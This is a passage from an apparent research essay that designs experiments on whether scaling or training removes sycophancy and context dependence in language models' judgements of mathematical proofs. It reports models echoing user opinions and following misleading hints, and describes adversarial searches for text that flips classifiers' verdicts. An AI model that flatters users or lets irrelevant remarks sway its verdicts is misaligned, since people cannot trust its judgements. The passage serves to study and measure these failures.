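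Studies in other settings have found opposite trends in sycophancy as model size increases. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), larger PaLM models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion on questions with no correct answer. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 per cent from the 8-billion to the 62-billion model and by another 10.0 per cent to the 540-billion model. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size in small models that process images and text. A straight line fitted to this decline would eventually predict a negative rate, so it cannot show whether sycophancy levels off above zero.

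Within a single experiment, larger models can look more or less robust than smaller ones depending on the measure. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025), the share of exactly correct answers could fluctuate more in larger models when the input changed, but larger models were generally more robust by a separate measure of output fluctuation. Experimenters should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

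### Unfamiliar kinds of context

A developer could test whether a model trained to ignore one kind of irrelevant context will also ignore others. The developer would collect twelve kinds, such as requests that presuppose an answer, objections and changes of layout, and reserve four for testing. They would then train copies of the model on one, two, four or all eight of the remaining kinds.

If training can remove context dependence in general, the flip rate on the four reserved kinds should approach zero as training covers more of the others. A rate that levels off well above zero would favour the structural view, or at least show a limit of that training method. The test also needs some context that should change the verdict, such as a relevant definition, because otherwise a model that ignores everything outside the proof would get a perfect score. A reserved kind that closely resembles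 one used in training would make the method look more general than it is.

The consistency training experiments described earlier come close to this test. The training gave some protection against unfamiliar cues, but not reliably. Sadrieh also varied the number of wordings used in training, from one per task to an average of about six. More wordings generally made two small models more accurate and more consistent on new tasks. On familiar tasks, each additional wording helped less than the one before. But rewordings of an instruction are all one kind of context, so this does not show what would happen with a wider variety of contexts.

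In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes to classify emails as spam or not despite misleading text at the end of the prompt, and tested them with the text in other positions. When the text came 90 per cent of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the start, training did not reliably protect models of any size, although the researchers ran this test only once.

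### Models of equal skill

Researchers comparing models should not mistake a model's weakness for stable judgement. In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-3.5 never followed a misleading hint on a set of hard arithmetic problems, but did so in 24 to 32 per cent of cases on easier ones. Someone who compared it with a stronger model only on the hard problems could wrongly conclude that skill makes models more sycophantic.

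One remedy is to compare models that are equally accurate after a neutral prompt. A partly trained version of a large model might match a fully trained smaller one, for example. The experimenter also has to match the models' probabilities of judging each individual proof correctly. Suppose one model has an 80 per cent chance of judging each proof correctly, while another always judges the same 80 per cent of proofs correctly. Their overall accuracy is the same, but the first has many more uncertain verdicts that a remark could change.

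If matched models have very different flip rates after different training, then training strongly affects context dependence beyond its effect on skill. A floor would be more plausible if verdicts kept flipping at a similar rate under every kind of training, even on proofs that all the models judged correctly in every neutral trial. The neutral trials used to select these proofs must be separate from those used to measure the flip rate. Otherwise, later mistakes on proofs that a model first judged correctly by luck will look like effects of the context.

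Howe and colleagues came close to this design by counting only examples that a model had classified correctly before they added misleading text. On the spam task, both the smallest and the largest Pythia models were at least 98 per cent accurate without the added text. Larger models were not always harder to mislead, and one with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one with 124 million. Size also made no clear difference on a task closer to mathematical judgement, deciding whether the first of two words is longer. These models had no special training to resist misleading text, so the results count against relying on scale alone but not against training.

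### Ordinary contexts and the worst ones

Even if the average effect of irrelevant text becomes very small, someone who searches for a harmful context can still find one. Suppose that each irrelevant remark has a 0.1 per cent chance of changing the verdict on a proof, independently of the others. Someone who tries 1,000 remarks then has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. If training reduces the rate for each remark to 0.01 per cent, the chance of success with 1,000 remarks falls to 10 per cent, but trying 10,000 remarks raises it back to 63 per cent.

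An experimenter should report how often ordinary contexts flip a model's mathematical judgements, along with the worst result found by a stated amount of searching for contexts that flip them. If ordinary contexts rarely flipped the judgements but the search often succeeded, that would favour the view that every model has a context that breaks it, but it would count against the view that scaling leaves a substantial flip rate in ordinary use. If the search came to need more computation than is practical, context dependence would no longer matter much, even if a breaking context existed.

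Average and worst-case scores can move in opposite directions as models get larger. Sadrieh cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat had a higher average score than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its scores varied slightly more from one wording to another. The larger model scored only 9.4 per cent on its worst wording, about 45 points below its best.

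Howe and colleagues measured how much computation it took to find text that misled their classifiers. On several tasks, five rounds of training against such text reduced the search's success rate from above 90 to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. But when both the search and the training received twice as much computation, the search succeeded more often. This advantage shrank as models grew, so large enough models might take more computation to mislead than to protect. Training larger models on random text gave them little protection against text found by a stronger search, so good results with ordinary contexts may not extend to the worst ones.

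A search can also find text that changes the problem's meaning, so a new verdict may be correct. Someone has to check that the text is irrelevant. Ideally, they would also run a separate search limited to messages a user might plausibly write.

### Approval and verifiable rewards

To test whether training on approval causes much of the context dependence, a developer could train two copies of the same model on the same mathematical problems for the same number of steps. One copy would train on human approval and the other on verifiable rewards. The developer would then compare the flip rates of versions with equal neutral accuracy.

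If the second copy flipped far less often, that would show that the choice of reward matters and would support the view that training can reduce context dependence. Similar rates would be harder to interpret, because they might reflect a floor on context dependence, pretraining, or the stage in which both copies learned from example replies. A third copy could help separate these explanations. It would receive verifiable rewards for judging whether proofs are valid, with misleading requests attached equally often to valid and flawed proofs.

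Aravindan and Kejriwal recommend comparing models of identical size with different training, because their 13 models differed in both. The training stages that models share also matter, as research on preference training shows. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy grew roughly as a power law with the number of preference examples. It took at least 75,000 examples to match the sycophancy of the fully trained model, and leaving out over 70 per cent of the data made no difference. The paper therefore attributes sycophancy to the training method rather than to a few bad examples.

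*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges the idea that this stage is the main source of sycophantic examples. In three model families, individual examples from the two later stages were about equally sycophantic, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example replies as preference examples. Both findings can be right, because the number of sycophantic examples in a stage does not determine how strongly that stage changes the model's behaviour. Still, a developer who changed only the final reward might leave much of the sycophancy from earlier training in place.

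### The predictions side by side

The table assumes that both sides have agreed on the items, contexts and measures in advance.

| Test | If scaling or training can remove context dependence | If it is structural | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling curve | The flip rate falls below any floor named in advance | The rate levels off at a similar value in several families | Faulty items, sampling noise or too short a curve |
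| Unfamiliar contexts | Flips approach zero as training covers more kinds of context | Flips on unfamiliar kinds stop falling well above zero | Test contexts that resemble the training ones, or a model that ignores relevant text |
| Equal skill | Flip rates depend strongly on training and vanish on proofs the model has mastered | Mastered proofs still flip at a similar rate under every kind of training | Lucky guesses, or models matched only on average accuracy |
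| Worst contexts | Searches fail at any practical budget | With a floor, ordinary contexts keep causing flips; with only a breaking context, searches succeed but ordinary flips can become rare | A weak search, or text that changes the problem |
| Approval or verifiable rewards | Verifiable rewards produce far fewer flips at equal accuracy | The same flip rate remains under both rewards | Effects of the training stages that both models share |
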